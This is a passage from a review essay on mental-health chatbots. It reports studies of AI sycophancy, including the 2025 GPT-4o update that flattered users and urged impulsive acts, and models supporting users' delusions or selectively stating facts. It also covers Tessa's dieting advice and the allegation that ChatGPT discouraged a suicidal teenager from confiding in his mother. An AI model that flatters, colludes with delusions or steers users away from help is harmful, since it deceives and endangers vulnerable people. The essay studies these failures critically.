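In the most direct test, researchers at Meta generated 3,298 messages that 953 invented people might send, each designed to get a model to agree (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). In a made-up example of such a message, a student whose profile says that she works hard and hates confrontation might write, "My tutor marked me down out of spite, so there's no point asking for feedback." A model can acknowledge that the mark feels unfair, but it should not agree that the tutor acted out of spite, because it has no evidence of that.

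Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions. The simplest condition gave the model only the message. Another put a one-paragraph profile of the supposed writer before the message, and a third used a profile of somebody else. Other conditions added about 24,000 words of earlier conversation, either in character or about unrelated science and mathematics.

Another language model then graded each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, taking into account whether the user's claim was accurate, doubtful, a matter of values or a private experience that nobody could check. A reply counted as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. The model's verdict matched that of most of the human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

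| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the same person's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| Conversation in character, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Science and mathematics, no profile | −1.45 |

A rise of 6.97 percentage points is about one extra inappropriate reply for every 14 messages. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was just as large when the stakes for the user were high.

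Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the rise depended on the profile fitting the person and not on the extra text alone. This is a problem for personality adaptation because it suggests that a more accurate profile could produce more unwarranted agreement. But the researchers did not test trait scores on their own, and these may have less influence than a full description of a person.

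The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points over the conversation alone when that conversation was about science and mathematics, and only 1.82 when it was the user's own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model may give less weight to text that is further back, and a conversation that already reveals the person may make the profile partly redundant. The first reason would explain the drop after science and mathematics, which contained nothing about the user. This offers limited reassurance for counselling, because when someone opens a new chat, the stored profile is right next to their first message.

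The researchers advise designers not to treat a user's profile as neutral background. A chatbot might need to summarise the profile differently, or leave it out when the user needs correction. The same caution applies to old conversations that a chatbot retrieves, which also raised agreement. The 6.97 points do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, where few messages are designed to trap the model and stored memories are patchier.

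Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writer seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the writer seemed receptive. A counselling chatbot that behaved this way would be less likely to challenge a mistaken belief when the person seemed unwilling to reconsider it.

### Results that differ by model and by task

Real users' histories have less uniform effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 US students used a study chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models these histories, or profiles based on them, and asked for advice on personal dilemmas from Reddit. They counted how often a model failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

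Profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, which agreed more when given the full conversations instead. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result for one model, or one way of storing memories, applies to another.

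Memory systems also tend to bring up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's query, after allowing for length. On moral and social dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting sycophancy, where 100 is complete resistance, fell from 83 without memory to between 43 and 51 with it. Filtering the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

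Personalisation can also make a model more likely to question the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user descriptions that included Big Five personality traits. Another model compared each personalised reply with a generic one, so 50% would mean no difference. For open-ended personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The models often used the traits to suggest a different explanation of the problem.

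In moral dilemmas where Reddit readers had blamed the person asking, personalised replies were again warmer but assigned blame in much the same way. In debates, however, personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. Models were also more likely to give way to users whose descriptions suggested they liked validation.

These findings conflict less with the Meta study than they seem to. Kelley and Riedl assigned the descriptions at random and reworded the advice questions neutrally. The Meta researchers wrote each message to suit a particular person and to invite agreement, and they found that a profile had little effect when it did not fit the message. A distressed user's message is likely to be closer to the Meta messages, because it comes from the person in the profile and often contains a conclusion.

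Kelley and Riedl think a model giving advice acts as an adviser, who may question the premise, while a model in a debate acts as a peer, who looks for common ground. They compared different tasks rather than the same task in different roles, so this remains a hypothesis. If they are right, users who choose a chatbot that acts as a friend rather than a therapist, as the 2022 principle allows, might also get one that gives in to them sooner.

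### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025. It did not involve tailoring the model to each user. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

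OpenAI trains its models by rewarding replies that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw stored memories make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally did.

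The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Most of the experiments with adaptive chatbots also relied on users' reactions.

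User feedback does not always favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences between replies and found only a weak preference for the more agreeable reply, often where agreement was appropriate. How a developer defines a good reply may also matter. When the researchers had a model write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that "validate" users' views and penalised replies that challenged the user. A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately about 6 points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers had looked for values, such as supportiveness, that were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. But supportiveness is one of the first qualities a developer would want in a counselling chatbot.

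OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let poor behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. The earlier version of GPT-4o remained available. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users, some of whom had grown attached to it, protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers can still build products on it. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

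In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric problems who tried to draw out harmful replies. Newer versions behaved less worryingly than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Risk still tended to grow as a conversation went on. Replacing the first seriously worrying reply with a safer one also improved the chatbot's later replies for at least five turns.

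### How agreement can make an illness worse

Reassurance is the least obvious danger, because the chatbot may be telling the truth. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might touch a door handle and fear they have caught HIV. A chatbot correctly tells them they can't catch it that way, and the fear subsides. The relief reinforces the asking, so they ask again when the doubt returns, perhaps with a detail changed, and asking becomes a compulsion like repeated hand-washing.

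The standard psychological treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder is exposure and response prevention. A patient who fears contamination, for example, touches a door handle without washing or asking for reassurance afterwards. This teaches the patient that the feared event does not follow and that uncertainty is bearable. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that a chatbot can end the uncertainty before this learning happens. A relative eventually tires of the question or agrees with the therapist to stop answering, but a chatbot replies immediately, as often as the patient likes. A sycophantic chatbot may make matters worse by dwelling on unlikely ways in which the fear could be true.

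Zaboski and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with this learning. People with OCD also used technology to seek reassurance before chatbots. In *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, they described using search engines, social media and health sites for checking and reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users with OCD received the least worrying replies of any group, but their conversations lasted at most ten turns, so they may not show the harm of asking the same question every evening for months.

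A chatbot may help an anxious user avoid what they fear. For example, a student who is afraid of speaking in seminars asks whether she can miss one. The chatbot agrees that she needs rest and drafts an excuse. Her anxiety drops, which makes her more tempted to stay away next time, and she never finds out whether the seminar would have gone as badly as she expected. After several absences, she has more to catch up on and more reason to dread going back.

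A personality profile could make this worse by giving the program a respectable reason to agree. If it has recorded that she is an introvert, it can present her absence as looking after herself. Kelley and Riedl tested a similar conflict between a long-term goal and the user's immediate preference. Over ten rounds of pressure, the model increasingly favoured the immediate preference. Giving the model a description of the user did not strengthen this tendency, but it gave way significantly more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. A real user explaining why she cannot face a seminar would probably argue the same way.

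In the third case, the chatbot accepts a delusion. A user suggests that the program is conscious and has chosen him for a mission. The chatbot treats the idea as interesting and asks what the mission might be. His next message builds on that answer, and soon both write as if the mission were real. When he adds that he has stopped sleeping or taking his medication because of it, a sensible warning would contradict much of what the chatbot has already written.

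*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots support a user's delusion, using 30 simulated people based on features of 40 reported cases. Each simulated person had conversations with and without a delusion, and their distress followed the same course in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. The rate was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B, and between 53% and 61% for three smaller models that anyone can download and build into an app.

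When asked, the models recognised the distress about as often in delusional conversations as in ordinary ones, but the weaker models acted on it less often in the delusional ones. During the most dangerous part of the conversation, OLMo 3 7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of ordinary conversations but in only 22% of delusional ones. The longer a model had gone along with the user's premise, the less likely it was to intervene. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged statement makes a later objection harder, although their correlations cannot prove this.

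Restricting a chatbot to true statements would not be enough to stop sycophancy from misleading users. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user who updates a belief after each reply. A sycophantic chatbot could badly mislead even that user by selecting which facts to mention. For example, it might give someone who suspects the neighbours of spying accurate information about hidden cameras, but leave out facts that count against the suspicion. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the problem in the model but did not remove it.

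### What clinicians have recorded

Researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2026) and Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most commonly delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. These figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the search found only patients whose clinicians had mentioned chatbots in their notes. It also could not show how those patients would have fared without chatbots.

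Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had improved little after six weeks of medication for psychosis and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, but people with untreated psychosis also withdraw from others, which would leave him more time for the chatbot.

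Chatbots do flatter users in real conversations. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that chatbots had ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. They studied people whose conversations had already gone wrong, so the figure can't be generalized to ordinary users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Since they might, clinicians can ask patients what they discuss with chatbots and how the chatbots reply.

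### Warmth without agreement

Defenders of adaptation can reply that a chatbot can be both warm and honest. Therapists who treat psychosis learn to acknowledge that a patient is frightened without agreeing that anyone is following them, and to steer the conversation towards coping and safety. Aquilina and colleagues call this non-collusive empathy. In their simulations, GPT-5.5 achieved it while dismissing the user's feelings less than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Kelley and Riedl also found that a chatbot's advice can become warmer while challenging the user more.

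The separation takes deliberate effort, however. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Aquilina and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In the simulations, sustained emotional validation was also associated with fewer safety interventions, whether or not the user was deluded. Kelley and Riedl point out that users may take a warm, heavily hedged answer as agreement even when a careful reader would not.

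A chatbot could safely adapt its tone, length and pace to the user if its designers kept these things the same for every personality:

- which claims it accepts as true;
- whether an exercise includes the uncomfortable part, such as going to the seminar;
- when it stops answering the same request for reassurance;
- which signs make it bring in a human.

Developers could have the model decide what to say before it sees the profile, then use the profile only for the wording. They could check the result by sending the same message with opposite profiles and having clinicians compare the advice. A very agreeable user and a very disagreeable one should both be told that there is no evidence that the tutor acted out of spite, even if the wording is gentler for one of them.

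The user's clinical condition, however, should change the advice. Telling a healthy person once that a door handle is safe does no harm, but the same reassurance may feed the compulsion in someone with OCD. A chatbot cannot always identify the condition by itself. When Aquilina and colleagues had models check for delusions and plan a suitable response, the models supported delusions less often. But one model's check missed 80% of the delusional messages, and another's wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones. A clinician who has assessed the patient could tell the chatbot which reassurances to withhold and explain the reason to the patient before the chatbot first declines to answer.

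## Human supervision in two tested chatbots: Therabot and Tessa

A clinician can correct a chatbot's mistakes only if someone arranges for the clinician to see them. The chatbots Therabot and Tessa both had favourable randomised trials, but they were supervised very differently. At Dartmouth College in the US, staff monitored every message that Therabot exchanged with trial participants in 2024. A year earlier, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was offering Tessa to the public while closing its staffed helpline, and it learned from social media that Tessa was giving dieting advice.

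### How Dartmouth built Therabot

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began work on Therabot in 2019. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that more than 100 people spent about 100,000 hours on it before the trial. Much of the work went into example conversations between therapists and patients, based on CBT and its newer variants. The team used these to fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further on chosen examples. Most people who want a chatbot to act as a therapist just tell it to, which Jacobson considers the least reliable method.

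Valley News (2026) reports that the team trained its own model from scratch. However, Jacobson told Hepburn that the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two models that anyone could download. The team trained these existing models further on original conversations.

Therabot chooses exercises based on the problem the user describes. Someone who avoids people out of social anxiety, for example, would get exposure exercises. This tailors the content to symptoms and needs no estimate of personality. The developers also kept the chatbot's role fairly fixed. If a user says "I love you", Therabot asks about the feeling and does not return the affection.

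In tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Jacobson said this gave the team the confidence to start the trial. But as many as one reply in ten might still fall short, which was a good reason to have people monitor the replies.

### The trial and its results

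The researchers recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, people qualified through questionnaires on depression, anxiety and disordered eating, though Dartmouth's announcement describes the participants as diagnosed. The registered criteria excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

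At the start, 142 participants met the criteria for depression, 116 for generalised anxiety and 89 for a high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. About 60% were women and about 60% had a university degree. Nearly three-quarters were receiving no other treatment.

The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app prompted its users every day to talk. They could then continue for another four weeks without prompts. Only seven people dropped out. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial, gives these results:

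| Outcome | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score (0–27), Therabot | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| Change in depression score (0–27), waitlist | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| Advantage of Therabot for anxiety (d) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Advantage of Therabot for weight concerns (d) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Dartmouth publicised a 51% average fall in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures compare symptoms before and after, but people tend to sign up for a study when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel somewhat better a month or two later without treatment. If the waitlist group started with similar depression scores, its depressive symptoms fell by about 27% without the chatbot.

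The difference between the groups is the better measure of Therabot's effect. For depression, it was 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight. Clinicians usually regard a fall of five points in one person's score as meaningful. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than that, but part of the fall would probably have happened without Therabot. The difference between the groups was still larger than the 2.5 points in the Woebot trial, although the control group in that trial was given an ebook.

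Jacobson called Therabot's results comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so his comparison relies on other studies, whose patients may have been quite different.

### A bond with a program

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and co-authors, 2025) reported that 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot. Those who did sent an average of 260 messages on 24 different days and spent a little over six hours with it. Individual totals ranged from one message to 1,557.

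On a standard questionnaire about the therapeutic alliance, users gave an average score of 3.59, similar to the scores patients give human therapists. They rated Therabot's resemblance to a real therapist 4.90 out of 7 on average. Jacobson considers some attachment necessary, because a good alliance is associated with better results in ordinary therapy. The trial cannot show whether the alliance caused the improvement, since people who are getting better may come to like whatever they think is helping.

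Dartmouth reports that use of Therabot rose at times such as the middle of the night. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience who was not involved in the project, told Valley News that access at all hours could make people dependent. His own patients can reach him at any time in an emergency, but he deliberately does not make himself available at all hours for questions. Candido also pointed out that a chatbot responds only to typed words, whereas a therapist sees how a person behaves.

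Heinz acknowledged that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended, so his team builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. Someone who has confided in a program for weeks may need help finding care when access stops, even if they were never in danger, and crisis procedures don't address that need.

### What the staff did

Staff monitored all messages between participants and Therabot in near real time. Software also looked for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violence, and risky drug use or eating behaviour. It distinguished, for example, between a passing thought of death and a plan to die soon. When it detected a serious risk, a red button flashed in the app, offering emergency services and crisis lines. The software also paged the research team, who could contact the participant.

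Therabot kept talking throughout. Jacobson reasoned that a person who confides in a chatbot may refuse to call a helpline, and that ending the conversation would remove the one source of help they had accepted. This seems sensible when a human is about to call, but without that human, the same policy could leave someone in danger with only the chatbot to help them.

Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff checked replies after Therabot had sent them, so users saw any mistake before the correction. That delay may be acceptable for a poor suggestion about sleep, but a correction might come too late if the chatbot advised someone to stop taking a medicine.

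The participants sent roughly 26,000 messages in all, so staff corrected Therabot about once for every 2,000. That rate is low, but it depends on what staff counted as inappropriate. Medical advice is much easier to spot than a sympathetic reply that helps someone avoid a seminar, especially for a person reading thousands of messages.

The 15 safety interventions amount to one for every seven people given Therabot, though some people may have needed more than one. The trial had tried to exclude people under treatment for active suicidality. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 interventions in eight weeks, or 250 a day, and its staff would have some 25 million user messages to read.

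Jacobson therefore expects later trials to rely more on the software that classifies risk and less on people reading messages. If the software rates a message like the student's "I can't see the point of going on" as ordinary discouragement, a team that sees only alerts will never read it. Researchers could measure how often this would happen by continuing to read every message in one more trial and recording which interventions the software alone would have prompted.

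*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with lighter supervision, in which 125 people were given a prototype chatbot from the company Spring Health for two weeks. Software monitored the conversations and alerted clinicians, who read each flagged transcript within two hours. It flagged ten people, and the clinicians decided that none needed a call. Several had mentioned death while describing, for example, a panic attack or the loss of a relative.

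Ten false alarms are a minor drawback in a sensitive system. But the pilot excluded anyone who had thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether the software would catch a real emergency. Two hours might also be too long in an emergency.

### What a supervised trial against a waitlist can show

The Therabot trial tested the chatbot and its human supervisors together. Heinz himself said that no generative chatbot was ready to work unsupervised in mental health. The 28 interventions probably explain little of the average fall in symptoms, because most of the 106 users must have had few or none. They matter much more for the safety record, because nobody knows what would have happened to the people staff contacted if staff had not contacted them.

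A trial of this size also cannot rule out rare but serious harm. If unsupervised use led to a suicide attempt in one user out of 1,000, a trial of 106 people would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. A company that offered the chatbot without the staff would be offering something the trial did not test.

The waitlist comparison also makes it hard to tell which part of the treatment helped. Therabot's users had exercises based on CBT, but they also had daily prompts, someone or something to confide in, and the expectation that a new treatment would help. The waitlist group had to wait for all of these. The researchers tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. People told to wait may also put off trying to feel better by other means. The result is good evidence that having Therabot was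 better than waiting for it, but it doesn't show whether the specialist training helped or whether six hours with any friendly chatbot would have worked as well.

Researchers can answer that by giving the comparison group another chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) describes a pilot trial with this design. One group used a chatbot trained in solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on a person's goals and next steps. A second used a chatbot based on GPT-4o without that training, and a third only completed the assessments. The participants were not patients, so a trial with people as unwell as Therabot's users would still be needed.

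Testing whether a chatbot can match a therapist requires comparing the two directly, as *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) does in a randomised trial with young adults. The researchers opened the chatbot only for scheduled sessions, which makes the comparison fairer but removes the constant access that Therabot's developers consider one of its strengths.

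### Therabot in 2026

By July 2026, several further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to begin, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). One follow-up study, described in FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression*, tests a version called Therabot-CALM for people with cannabis use disorder who also have anxiety or depression. It is due to enrol 15 people for four weeks, with no comparison group. That may be enough to find out whether people will use the chatbot, but not whether it works. The study excludes people with current psychosis or a moderate to high risk of suicide, as TrialX notes, so it will add little evidence about the users who most need a handover.

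Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to the public with clinical monitoring. They had earlier considered a non-profit, according to Dawn. In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in research studies, and Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether it would be released. He doubted that the US device regulator would ever approve a product designed to keep changing.

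Therabot has changed since 2024. Jacobson says the team replaces the underlying models as better ones appear but keeps the training conversations, which makes their behaviour more consistent. A newer model may well give better replies, but the published results are for the versions built on Falcon and Llama 2. They also don't apply to two unrelated products called Therabot that Valley News found, one of which uses GPT-4 to analyse people's chats for relationship problems.

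### Tessa as a scripted prevention programme

Tessa, a chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders, changed after its trial. Psychologists at Washington University in St Louis and their colleagues designed it, and the company X2AI, later called Cass, supplied the software. Tessa used scripted replies to lead users through a series of short conversations about body image and healthy eating.

In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group than in the waitlist group (d of about 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six). The Tessa group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder.

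An effect of 0.20 is small but respectable for prevention, because Tessa was cheap to run and could reach many women before they became ill. The trial did not test whether the chatbot could treat an eating disorder or help someone in a crisis.

Scripted replies could also go wrong. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues described a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities, because the program had treated her message as the positive answer its script was written to handle. But the designers could find and rewrite the line responsible.

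### The helpline closes and Tessa gives dieting advice

NEDA had run its helpline for more than 20 years. A few paid employees trained and supervised up to 200 volunteers, who answered people by phone, text and online chat. In March 2023, shortly after the employees voted to form a union, NEDA told them it would close the service. The volunteers would finish at the beginning of June.

NEDA said that more people in crisis were contacting the helpline, that volunteers were not equipped for this, and that waiting times and legal liability had become serious problems. The employees accused it of trying to break their union, which it denied. The two sides also disagreed about Tessa's role in the change. NEDA's leaders said that a chatbot could not replace human contact and that they had never intended it to. Yet in its message to volunteers about the closure, NEDA presented Tessa as part of its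 move towards automated help.

At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice. It had recommended that she lose weight steadily, count calories, weigh herself every week and measure her body fat. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tested the chatbot and got similar advice. Counting and restricting food can be part of an eating disorder, so this advice could encourage a relapse in someone prone to one, even though a doctor might give some of it to a patient with a weight-related illness.

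A NEDA official first called Maxwell's account a lie, then withdrew the comment after seeing the screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down within about a day of the first posts. It said that the chatbot might have given harmful information unrelated to the prevention programme, and that such advice contradicted NEDA's policies.

Wells reported the competing explanations in an article for the US public radio network NPR, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023). Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the company had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added generative AI to help Tessa answer questions, and that the contract allowed this. NEDA said it had neither known about nor approved the change. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the research, said her team had designed and tested a program with fixed replies.

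If all three accounts are accurate, each party had a plausible reason to think Tessa was working properly. The researchers had a favourable trial, the company had a contract, and the association had an evidence-backed program. But no one had made sure that a clinician would test the new version before the public used it. Asking it how to lose weight would have been an obvious check for a chatbot on an eating-disorder website.

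### What the evidence for Tessa could support

The 2022 trial remains reasonable evidence for the scripted programme when used by women at risk of an eating disorder who were not yet ill. It did not test answers composed by the language model that Cass added afterwards. The users had also changed, since anyone could open Tessa on NEDA's website, including people who already had an eating disorder or were recovering from one.

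NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the association had not seen such replies before. That would be more reassuring if clinicians had been reading the conversations, as Therabot's staff did. Any monitoring that existed missed the dieting advice until users published it. Supervision like Therabot's would not have prevented Tessa's first bad reply, but someone would probably have noticed it, contacted the user and told the developers.

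An organisation that adopts a tested chatbot could require the supplier to get its approval before changing how the program composes replies. Clinicians could then put the same difficult questions to the old and new versions. This would cost much less than repeating a trial of 700 people, which would be necessary only if the change was large enough to cast doubt on the original result.

Such checks would have kept the dieting advice from the public, but they would not have made Tessa a substitute for the helpline. A father might call because his daughter has stopped eating and he doesn't know which clinic will take her. A volunteer can ask how long she has gone without food, look for a clinic and tell him when to go to a hospital instead. Another caller might be a woman who has relapsed and wants to talk to someone who has recovered. Tessa's script offered conversations about body image,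 which would not have given either caller the help they wanted even if the script had worked perfectly.

NEDA may have been right that volunteers should not handle emergencies. That was a reason to transfer emergency callers to trained crisis counsellors, and perhaps to offer Tessa to people who were worried about their bodies but not yet ill. To justify replacing the helpline with a chatbot, NEDA would have needed evidence from the helpline's callers.

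## The Adam Raine case and the problem of recognising a crisis

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI over his death that August. ChatGPT kept conversations going when users mentioned suicide but could not alert anyone, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Staff in the Therabot trial, by contrast, could read participants' messages and contact them.

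### What the family alleges and how OpenAI answers

Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, but over seven months he wrote more and more about his distress, according to PPC Land, a marketing-news site that summarised the complaint. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet no safeguard ended the conversations or brought in a human. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

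The family also alleges that ChatGPT once discouraged Adam from talking to his mother about his pain. If so, it not only failed to hand him over to a human but also steered him away from someone who could have stepped in. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's argument that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material.

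In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. According to the family, OpenAI replaced clearer limits on conversations about self-harm with an instruction that ChatGPT stay in them without encouraging self-harm. The family now accuses the company of intentional misconduct, a more serious charge than the "reckless indifference" alleged in the first complaint.

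OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. The company said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

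Both sides' numbers could be right. A hundred referrals suggest that ChatGPT often recognised that something was wrong, which supports OpenAI's claim that it tried to help. They also support the family's complaint that nothing more happened after the first few referrals failed. A referral leaves the next step to the user, and a boy who has already ignored dozens of them will probably ignore more.

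Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but crisis safeguards are meant for people with such a history.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in the California courts and paused them until a trial judge was appointed, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The California Superior Court's February 2026 order lists the Raines' case among them. Judge Ethan Schulman took over the proceeding and in August approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

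By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial has yet tested the Raines' allegations. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, so the families say OpenAI's design choices were defects. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, so those strict rules do not apply. Courts have usually taken that view of software, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If OpenAI wins on this point, the families could still claim negligence, but they would have to show that the company did not take reasonable care.

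Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. The harms they cite include a failure to discourage suicide.

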